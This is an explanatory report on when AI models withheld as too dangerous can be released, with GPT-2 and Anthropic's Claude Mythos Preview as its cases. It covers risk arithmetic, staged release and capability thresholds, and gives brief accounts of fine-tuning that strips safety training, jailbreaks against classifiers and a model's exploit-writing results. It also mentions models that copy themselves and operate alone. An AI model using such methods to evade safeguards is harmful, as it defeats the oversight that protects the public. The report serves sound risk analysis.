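# Whether an AI model judged too dangerous to release can later become safe to release

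## What "too dangerous to release" means and what can change

AI developers sometimes decline to release a finished model because they judge that it would help people do serious harm. OpenAI did so in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generated text, and Anthropic did so in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. OpenAI followed with a public release within nine months, and Anthropic within about two months. Withholding here means deciding not to make a finished model generally available, even if selected users get it. General release means that anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, or that the developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

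Whether a model is judged "too dangerous to release" depends on the form of access and the state of the world as well as the model itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a model's capabilities "an imperfect proxy for risk", since harm also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI can sign, lists the release strategy, the number of users, the ease of removing guardrails and the chance of theft as sources of risk alongside the model's capabilities.

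*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is by Tse, Galeev and colleagues at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. In their scheme, the danger a release creates depends on the model's capability, the likely attackers and the deployment environment, while the danger society can absorb depends on its resilience. The same capability can therefore be above the threshold at one date and below it at another. A developer who withholds a model in spring and releases it in autumn has not necessarily contradicted itself, but it should explain what changed.

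### Forms of access and whether a developer can reverse them

With hosted access, the model runs on the developer's computers and people use it through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for abuse, block requests, close accounts, fix a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off. None of these steps can take back what users have already obtained. For example, someone who found a software flaw with the model's help still knows about it after losing their account.

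Restricted access lets only vetted users, such as organisations that defend software, use the model. If those users work through the developer's servers, the developer keeps every control just described and has far fewer people to monitor. Some schemes instead let approved users download the model, and the developer then relies on them not to share their copies.

Published weights are different because nobody can recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Publication also weakens the model's safeguards, the measures that limit what users can get from it. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), and Tse and colleagues cite research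 in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. Few people need the skill to do this, because one professional team can strip the safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download.

For this reason they argue that a model with published weights should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, and that testers should measure what a well-funded attacker could extract from it after fine-tuning. The argument seems sound, though they also point out that the largest models need so much computing power to run and modify that, for now, the danger comes mostly from well-resourced attackers.

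Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages over two weeks. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the company presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to harden it first. The company reported that the model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor. Vetted security partners examined the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened wider access through a programming interface, and it released the weights on 28 August. Tse and colleagues offer this sequence as an example of staged release, though some of them work for the company they are describing. Z.AI could have withdrawn access at any of the earlier stages, but it cannot take back the weights now that they are public.

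### Expected harm, with an invented example

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A rough formula for misuse multiplies three quantities:

H = N × p × D

Here H is expected harm, N is the number of would-be attackers who have the capability, p is the chance that each one succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. Total risk, which some writers call absolute risk, is the value of H for the whole world if the developer releases the model. The baseline is the situation with which one compares the release. Marginal risk is what the release adds:

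marginal risk = H with release − H without release

Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what other sources already provide. Researchers measure it by giving people a task, letting some use the model and others only a source such as the internet, and comparing the results. Uplift can affect any part of the formula, since a model may bring in more attackers, raise each one's chance of success or open up more valuable targets.

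In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built a much fuller version of this calculation for nine kinds of cyberattack. They added a fourth factor, the number of attempts per attacker per year, and broke each attack into steps with separate chances of success. In seven of the nine cases, they estimated that expected harm was higher when attackers had the AI of the time than in a baseline world with little or no use of AI. No single factor accounted for the increase. They found that the nine cybersecurity experts they consulted on one of the attacks differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, and they advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. That caution applies even more strongly to a formula with three terms, whose purpose is to show which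 quantity a given change affects.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack and 100 of them already have a tool as good as the withheld model. Each person with such a tool makes one attempt, which has a 2% chance of succeeding and would do $1 million of damage. Anyone without one fails. If the developer withholds the model, expected harm is 100 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $2 million. Releasing it without safeguards gives all 1,000 people the capability and raises expected harm by $18 million, to $20 million.

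The table shows how those figures move when one thing changes and everything else stays put.

| Situation (invented figures) | Harm without release | Harm with release | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 million | $20 million | $18 million |
| Safeguards stop 95% of the 900 new users | $2 million | $2.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Defences halve the chance of success | $1 million | $10 million | $9 million |
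| Rivals' models equip 800 of the 1,000 | $16 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| Chance of success was really 0.5% | $0.5 million | $5 million | $4.5 million |

The row about rivals shows why a figure for marginal risk means little without a stated baseline. The release adds $4 million in harm compared with a world where rivals have already equipped 800 attackers. Compared with the earlier world, where only 100 attackers had the tool, the same attackers and damage amount to an increase of $18 million.

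Developers have chosen different baselines. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI compared biological and chemical help from its models with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI as its baseline. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that Anthropic used a 2023 baseline when it assessed a model before adding safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that the baseline could also be human performance, the company's own previous model or a competitor's current one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* adds that developers' policies don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they mean.

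### Four reasons for reversing a decision

A developer who withheld a model and now wants to release it can point to better safeguards, better defences, equally capable tools available elsewhere, or a first risk estimate that was too high. All four reduce the last column of the table, but they have very different effects on the world.

**Better safeguards** reduce the number of attackers who can get dangerous help from the model. A developer might train it to refuse such requests, vet its users, or add classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the usual terms, inherent risk for the risk before such measures and residual risk for what remains after them. A model can become acceptable to release because its residual risk has fallen, even if its inherent risk has not. In the example,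 safeguards cut the addition from $18 million to $0.9 million. The world is still no safer than it was while the developer withheld the model, because the 100 attackers with another tool carry on as before and 45 new ones get through. Better safeguards therefore justify release only if its benefits are worth the remaining $0.9 million. They also suit hosted access far better than published weights, for the reasons already given.

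**Better defences** are the only change in the list that reduces harm whether or not the model is released. If software makers repair the flaws that attackers rely on, every attacker is less likely to succeed, including the 100 who never needed this model. Harm without release falls from $2 million to $1 million. Defences alone do not justify release in this example, because releasing the model would still bring harm to $10 million, five times the original baseline. If the safeguards are added, 145 attackers, each with a 1% chance of success, would cause $1.45 million in harm, which is less than the original $2 million. A developer could then truthfully say that the world is safer than it was before the new defences and the release, but withholding the model with the same defences in place would have kept harm to $1 million.

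**Equal tools elsewhere** reduce the harm that withholding prevents. Once rivals have equipped 800 of the 1,000 attackers, withholding this model prevents $4 million of expected harm, down from $18 million. That may be a fair reason to release it, especially if honest users are going without something valuable, and several companies' safety policies contain clauses about rivals' models. But nobody is safer, because expected harm without the release has risen from $2 million to $16 million, and releasing the model would still bring the total to the $20 million the developer originally feared. The $4 million figure also assumes that an attacker who has one such model gains nothing from a second. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm together than any one of them alone.

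**Correcting a first estimate that was too high** changes what the developer knows, not the danger itself. Perhaps testers assumed a 2% chance of success and later trials show 0.5%. Every risk figure then falls to a quarter of its former value, and the developer withheld the model because of a mistaken belief, though possibly a reasonable one at the time. It is hard to tell a real correction from a convenient one. A quiet few months during which attackers did not have the model are almost no evidence of what they would have done with it. Controlled comparisons of people working with and without the model are better evidence, as is the experience of vetted users who had access. Later tests can also raise an estimate. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* tells signatories to be at least as skilled at eliciting a model's abilities as the relevant attackers would be, because weak testing makes a dangerous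 model look safe.

### How risk can rise after release

The same quantities keep changing after the model is released. A new jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, can suddenly undo part of the case for release. In the invented example, if the safeguards came to stop only half of the 900 new users, the addition would rise from $0.9 million to $9 million. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made progress against such attacks but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* therefore has signatories consider both whether their safeguards work when tested and how likely they are to become more or less effective.

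People also build better tools around a model. Scaffolding, the additional software that helps a model do certain tasks, can raise an attacker's chance of success without any change to the weights. If it raised that chance from 2% to 4%, the same attackers would do twice the damage. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to test again whenever the tools, the training or the form of release changes materially, rather than rely on the earlier assessment.

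When a model becomes cheaper to use, more attackers use it. Cornelißen gives 217 GB as the minimum for GLM-5.3 and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. That hurdle must keep many people from running the model themselves, but it will protect against misuse only as long as the hardware stays expensive, and Z.AI cannot replace that protection.

Theft can put a hosted model's weights outside its developer's control. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. If thieves took the weights in the example, removed the safeguards and gave the model to everyone who wanted it, the addition would return to the full $18 million. Thieves can also take a withheld model, so its developer still has to guard it.

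## Two withheld models and their later release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI eventually published the version of GPT-2 it had withheld. It mostly argued that the danger looked smaller than it had feared and that others could build the same thing anyway. Anthropic has never put Claude Mythos Preview on general release. In June 2026 it instead released a later model, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, and said that the danger was still there but that the company could now block it.

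### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (weights). OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue an opening with several coherent paragraphs. But OpenAI reported that people usually needed a few tries to get a good sample, that only about half the samples were reasonable even on subjects common in its training data, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

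OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists the misuses the company had in mind: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. People could already do these things by hand, but OpenAI worried that automation would make them easier, so that more people would do them and each person could do far more. In the formula H = N × p × D, that means a larger N and more attempts per attacker, without much change in the damage from each attempt.

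OpenAI held back the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. It published a much smaller version for researchers to experiment with, code for generating text from it, and a technical paper. The announcement does not contain the words "too dangerous to release", which The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* attributes to OpenAI, and its language is much more tentative. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right, and knew that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems.

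### Nine months of staged release

The February announcement had no timetable for the larger versions, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI revised its position in May, when it adopted what it called staged release. The company would publish larger and larger versions and study the effects of each before deciding on the next. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the process, give the dates and sizes. (OpenAI's earlier posts put the three smaller sizes at 117, 345 and 762 million.)

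| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version published | OpenAI's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could train one like it |
| August | 774 million | Little evidence of misuse, useful applications, advice from partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Barely more convincing than the August version, and still no strong evidence of misuse |

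In May OpenAI also began sharing the two largest versions with outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. A group at the University of Oregon tested it for bias, and another at the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect text from fine-tuned versions. OpenAI published a large collection of samples from all four versions so that others could build detectors too.

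Some of the results were discouraging. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. The company said that such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models. Detection software's accuracy was in the low to mid-90s, but OpenAI thought that real use would need at least 99.9%. When few articles are fake, even a detector that correctly classifies 95% of each kind can flag mostly genuine ones. If 100 of 10,000 articles come from a machine, it catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 495 genuine articles.

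OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring public forums, including some with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found no clear sharing of malicious code. They did find people discussing misuse, but those people showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. These findings were useful evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about governments and organised criminals, whom they describe as the most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse the model, and the hardest to observe.

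Meanwhile, other people were rebuilding GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, and researchers at Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. According to Solaiman and colleagues, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish a replica but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, because it had already described the model and released smaller versions, and a motivated group could use these to reproduce the full model.

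OpenAI completed the staged release in November by publishing the full model. It cited a Cornell survey in which people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and noted that other developers had released larger models since August. It also hoped that publishing the full model would help people detect GPT-2's writing and give later developers a complete example of a staged release.

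The credibility comparison deserves some suspicion. The full model gained only 0.19 points over the August version, but it gained 0.84 over the May version, which had scored 6.07. The last step looked small partly because OpenAI measured it against a model it had already released. A developer could justify almost any final model this way if it made the steps small enough. OpenAI's argument is stronger than that because it also had a few months' experience of how people used the 774-million version, though it relied on the same monitoring of forums.

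Other findings counted against release. The Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. The best detector of GPT-2's output was still only about 95% accurate. OpenAI released the model anyway, without technical safeguards. It was therefore relying on two of the four reasons for reversing a decision: a lower estimate of the danger, and the fact that others could already build an equivalent model.

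### Whether OpenAI's caution was a mistake

Opinion split at once. According to The Decoder, some researchers thought the decision wise, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. The online magazine The Gradient published both sides in 2019. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* accused the company of ending its "love affair with open source". *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* replied, in effect, that faking media had never been so easy, that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth, and that researchers had to take misuse into account if their field was to keep progressing. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) appeared on the website fast.ai the day after the announcement. It made a case for release on the grounds that this side had not yet had much thoughtful input, but did not claim to know the right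 answer.

The Decoder quotes a more practical objection from Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia. She said staging the release did little good because the work was so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent. The replications largely support her objection. Still, as of August nobody had publicly released a full-size model, even though several groups could have. OpenAI's delay and other researchers' restraint kept the full model out of general circulation for at least six months.

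GPT-2 did not lead to the feared flood of machine-written disinformation. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, a newsletter article from April 2026, calls the concern overblown. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that GPT-2 was harmless but thinks the worry was very reasonable at the time, because OpenAI did not know what the model could do.

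Mowshowitz's view seems the better one. The best evidence comes from after November 2019, when anyone could download the full model, fine-tune it and use it without supervision, and it still caused no disaster. OpenAI's first estimate of the risk was too high. But withholding the model was a mistake only if OpenAI should have known this in February, or if the drawbacks of waiting outweighed the benefits. Researchers had to make do with smaller models, and some people took the next warning less seriously. Those were fairly small drawbacks for a nine-month delay that helped show how dangerous the model was. OpenAI could also end the delay whenever it liked, but it could never have undone publication.

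The delay could also be justified even if no disaster followed. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay's purpose as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The paper also suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access to a model, since testers chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

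Few developers followed OpenAI's example. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes one failed attempt. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. According to The Decoder, most of the industry settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it.

### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview

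On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to sell to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes this decision largely to the model's skill in cybersecurity. The model could find vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker into a program, and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. It could do both for zero-days, flaws that the software's makers don't know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Defenders need these abilities to repair software, but selling the model to the public would also give them to attackers.

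In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe placing the model in a sealed-off computer with a program's source code, asking it in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and leaving it to work. They told each copy of the model to begin with a different file to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine that answered an ordinary internet connection. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a remote computer overnight and had a working exploit in the morning.

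Mythos Preview improved more at writing exploits than at finding flaws. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, or in 72% of its attempts according to Understanding AI. Carlini and colleagues also ran the models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause on a scale of one to five, where five means the attacker controls what the program does next. Opus 4.6's highest grade was a three, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched targets. The gap was smaller on CyberGym, a public test of reproducing known flaws from a description, where Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

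Anthropic qualified the Firefox figure by noting that the testers had removed the browser's outer layers of defence and that nearly every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already repaired. Without those two flaws, the model still beat its predecessors, but according to Understanding AI it usually made only partial progress. None of these exploits would have let a website take over the computer of someone using the real Firefox.

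Outside testers found limits as well. Anthropic reports that an early version was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would have taken an expert more than ten hours. The network had weak security and nobody defending it. The same version failed at a simulation of an industrial control network, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed environment for running untrusted programs).

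Outsiders also had difficulty checking the larger claims in April. Carlini and colleagues reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities but could not responsibly describe the more than 99% that were still unpatched. To partly address this, they published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which would let them prove later what they had known and when. They also hired security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and the contractors' severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of them.

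In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) published further evidence in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. They named exploit-writing as one of the main motives for the restricted release and reported on two new tests by academic researchers. In the first, Mythos Preview gained full control of the target in 21 of 41 cases drawn from the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. No other model using the same surrounding software gained full control in any case. In the second, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of 898 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic staff ran the Claude models in both tests, though the researchers who made the first test checked the results.

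Anthropic had much stronger evidence for its April decision than OpenAI had in 2019, because it had working exploits rather than a plausible story about what people might do with easily generated text. The developer Simon Willison, quoted in The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he expected that the caution was warranted this time. Independent testers later assessed how far ahead of other models Mythos Preview really was.

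### Whether Anthropic's own policy required the decision

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the company to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

The assessment under that policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (ones that act against their users' or developers' wishes) and the automation of research. Hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold the model, was not one of these categories. Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophe remained low in each category. It treated the model as possibly able to help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, and it already had classifiers and other protections against this. It judged that the model fell short of the thresholds for novel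 weapons and automated research. Two months earlier, in version 3.0, the company had changed the policy to put less weight on whether a model crosses a fixed line and more on an overall judgement of risk.

Mowshowitz found it alarming that the policy had not caught the problem, and odd that Anthropic left hacking out as a major category when it already knew about the model. He was also reassured that the company did the sensible thing without a rule requiring it. Both reactions seem right. The decision to withhold the model shows that Anthropic would make some sacrifice because of a danger its policy had missed. But if no written threshold required the company to withhold the model, there was also none for deciding when to stop withholding it, or for outsiders to use in judging the later release.

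Because Anthropic acted at its own discretion, people looked for motives besides security. Understanding AI suggested two. Anthropic was short of computing power, and a leaked draft had described the model as very expensive to run. The company might also have wanted to keep competitors from learning from its best model. The prices fit the first explanation. Partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. When Anthropic released a model of this class in June, it charged less than half as much. All of this is consistent with the security argument, but it means Anthropic probably gave up less by withholding the model than a company with spare computing power would have.

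### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave restricted access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the participants were eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source programs. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

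The contracts limited partners to cybersecurity work, and Anthropic relied on its choice of partners to prevent misuse. Classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block anything, because a defender often needs to write an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the delay. Carlini and colleagues wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. They expected such models to favour defenders in the long run but thought that attackers might gain in the short term, particularly if developers released them carelessly. In the announcement of the programme, Anthropic made wider release depend on safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous Opus model. It said that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available, but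 hoped eventually to offer models of the same class.

These two aims could easily take different amounts of time. Anthropic thought defending the world's software might take years, while a classifier could be ready in months. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how much repair work would have to come first, or name a test the safeguards would have to pass.

### What Anthropic released in June 2026

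Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. In its launch post, the company wrote that it had been improving its safeguards over the previous few months and that "they are now robust enough for a general release". Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, gave *Fortune* the same reason (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

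Some press coverage blurred the distinction between Fable 5 and Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says Anthropic released a public version of "this model" less than three months after judging it too disruptive, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) calls Fable 5 a version of Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models more exactly describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model, with the same weights, and Mythos Preview as an earlier model of the same class.

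| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 |
| Underlying model | An earlier model | The new model | The same new model |
| Users at launch | Glasswing partners and other selected organisations | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview | Anyone |
| Cybersecurity requests | Monitored, not blocked | Safeguards lifted | A weaker model answers, or the system blocks the request |
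| Price per million input and output tokens | $25 and $125 | $10 and $50 | $10 and $50 |

Anthropic did not release the model it had withheld, but the new model is no safer without its safeguards. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores modestly above Mythos Preview on hacking tests and far above Claude Opus 4.8, the best model available to the public until then. Someone who could use Fable 5 without its safeguards would therefore have a model at least as capable as the one Anthropic refused to sell in April. Anthropic says that people could misuse Fable 5 to cause serious damage if it lacked those safeguards.

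The safeguards are classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier detects one of these in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5 and the user is told. A later revision of the system card describes another classifier that does the same for work on building frontier AI models. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions never trigger a switch. For hacking, an ordinary user of Fable 5 therefore gets roughly the help that Opus 4.8 already offered, unless they get past the classifiers. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak by the launch, though Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. Anthropic suspended access to both models later that month and then restored it.

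Of the four reasons for reversing a decision, this release rested almost entirely on better safeguards. Anthropic did not say that it had overestimated Mythos Preview or that defenders had finished their repairs. It praised the work of Glasswing's partners, but its argument for release would have been the same if they had patched nothing, because it depended on keeping hacking help away from the public altogether. In 2019 OpenAI had argued almost the reverse, that people could have the whole model because it wasn't very dangerous. Cheng and colleagues had predicted in late May that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in six to twelve months. Fable 5 came out 18 days later, but if its safeguards worked, it did not fulfil that prediction for hacking.

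The June release also raised the danger of biological weapons, which had played little part in April. Anthropic judged that the new model still fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant disease specialists, which suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise. The trial was small, but it worried Anthropic enough that it routes most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. The company described the remaining risk of a catastrophe from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

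To launch quickly, Anthropic set the classifiers to err on the side of caution, even though they would block some harmless requests from scientists and security workers. It planned to narrow them later. It also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Nolan notes that the launch came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. That gave it an obvious reason to want its best product on sale. The timing is a good reason not to rely on the company's confidence in its safeguards, though it doesn't show that they were inadequate.

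Anthropic has kept this arrangement since, offering a Fable model with safeguards to the public and a Mythos model to vetted users. Fable 5.1 followed in September. In October Anthropic replaced the original Glasswing access with a wider three-tier programme, in which security teams could apply for models with fewer blocks, including Mythos 5.1. It introduced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and at the end of the month it paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

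## The case for a fixed capability threshold

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, no written rule required it to do so or determined when it could stop. Supporters of a fixed capability threshold think a developer should settle both questions before a model exists. The developer would decide which abilities are too dangerous to offer without certain protections, publish that decision, and keep to it even if months pass or a rival crosses the threshold.

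Under a fixed threshold, a developer can still release a withheld model, but only if it puts the stated protections in place or shows that the ability has become less dangerous. The threshold allows Anthropic's argument for releasing Claude Fable 5, that its safeguards were now strong enough, but not OpenAI's 2019 argument that other groups could build GPT-2 anyway.

### Why a company would bind itself in advance

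Once a developer has finished a model, withholding it costs money every day, while the harm from release is uncertain and would mostly fall on other people. Test results near the threshold usually have more than one reasonable reading, and the company has a motive to choose the one that permits release. Developers can more easily be honest about the danger if they set the threshold a year earlier, when nobody knows which product it will delay. Setting it early also gives staff who want to launch the model a reason to build the required safeguards during that year.

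In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement to the British government, describes this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic (2026) later reported that the policy had pushed it to develop better safeguards. To meet its standard for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, it built increasingly accurate classifiers, and it activated the full set of protections in May 2025. The company might have built these safeguards without the policy, but the commitment argument predicts this effect.

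A stated threshold also makes it easier to check whether a company is following its own policy. After a year under its 2023 policy, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These were small lapses, and the company reported them itself, but it could identify them only because the policy set specific rules instead of just promising good judgement.

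The remaining arguments concern other companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how a race to the bottom can start. Companies set different thresholds and often rely on private tests, so one company can release models faster while claiming to be as careful as its competitors. The others then feel pressure to match it. A common minimum would reduce that pressure, since each company could see that its rivals faced the same requirement.

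Some evidence suggests that published commitments spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anterola and colleagues cite METR's finding that nine of twelve company policies contained capability thresholds and nine contained conditions for halting deployment. It is much less clear that companies will keep these commitments when doing so becomes expensive.

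### Why crossing the line is not a permanent ban

Most thresholds require safeguards once a model crosses them. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe. It set up a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model at level 2 showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. A catastrophe meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

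Anthropic used different tests to set a model's level and to decide whether to release it. To set the level, testers measured the model's underlying abilities, ignoring any safety training that someone could easily remove. To decide on release, experts attacked the complete product with its safeguards running. Anthropic could release the model if these experts failed to get help that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. A model that failed the release test could therefore pass it later while staying at level 3.

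Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also covers models already on sale. If the company could not protect one adequately, it would replace it with a weaker model and restore the original once the safeguards met the standard. As a quicker interim measure, it could have a weaker model handle particular subjects, as it later did with Fable 5. The main exception is a model whose weights are published. Anthropic warned in both versions of the policy that such a model might never pass the release test because its safeguards are so easy to remove, which makes this kind of threshold close to a ban for developers that publish their weights.

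Withholding a model, even temporarily, also deprives people of its benefits. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that more dangerous models would probably also be more useful, and might help to prevent catastrophes. Its policy therefore allowed it to give vetted users access to dangerous but valuable abilities, for uses such as cancer research. This recovers some of the benefits, but any vetting scheme will exclude some people who would have used the model well.

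Supporters of thresholds can reply that a company should weigh those benefits when it sets the threshold, rather than when it has a product waiting. That works if the company can foresee the benefits. In 2024 Anthropic declined to set a threshold for hacking, partly because it thought the same abilities might help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary. That uncertainty was reasonable, but it left the company without a threshold when the ability arrived.

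### What to do when tests cannot settle the question

A threshold is only useful if someone can tell whether a model has crossed it. The 2023 policy therefore built in a margin. Anthropic would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. It aimed for the tests to trigger while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A year later it conceded that the science was not good enough to determine the size of the margin.

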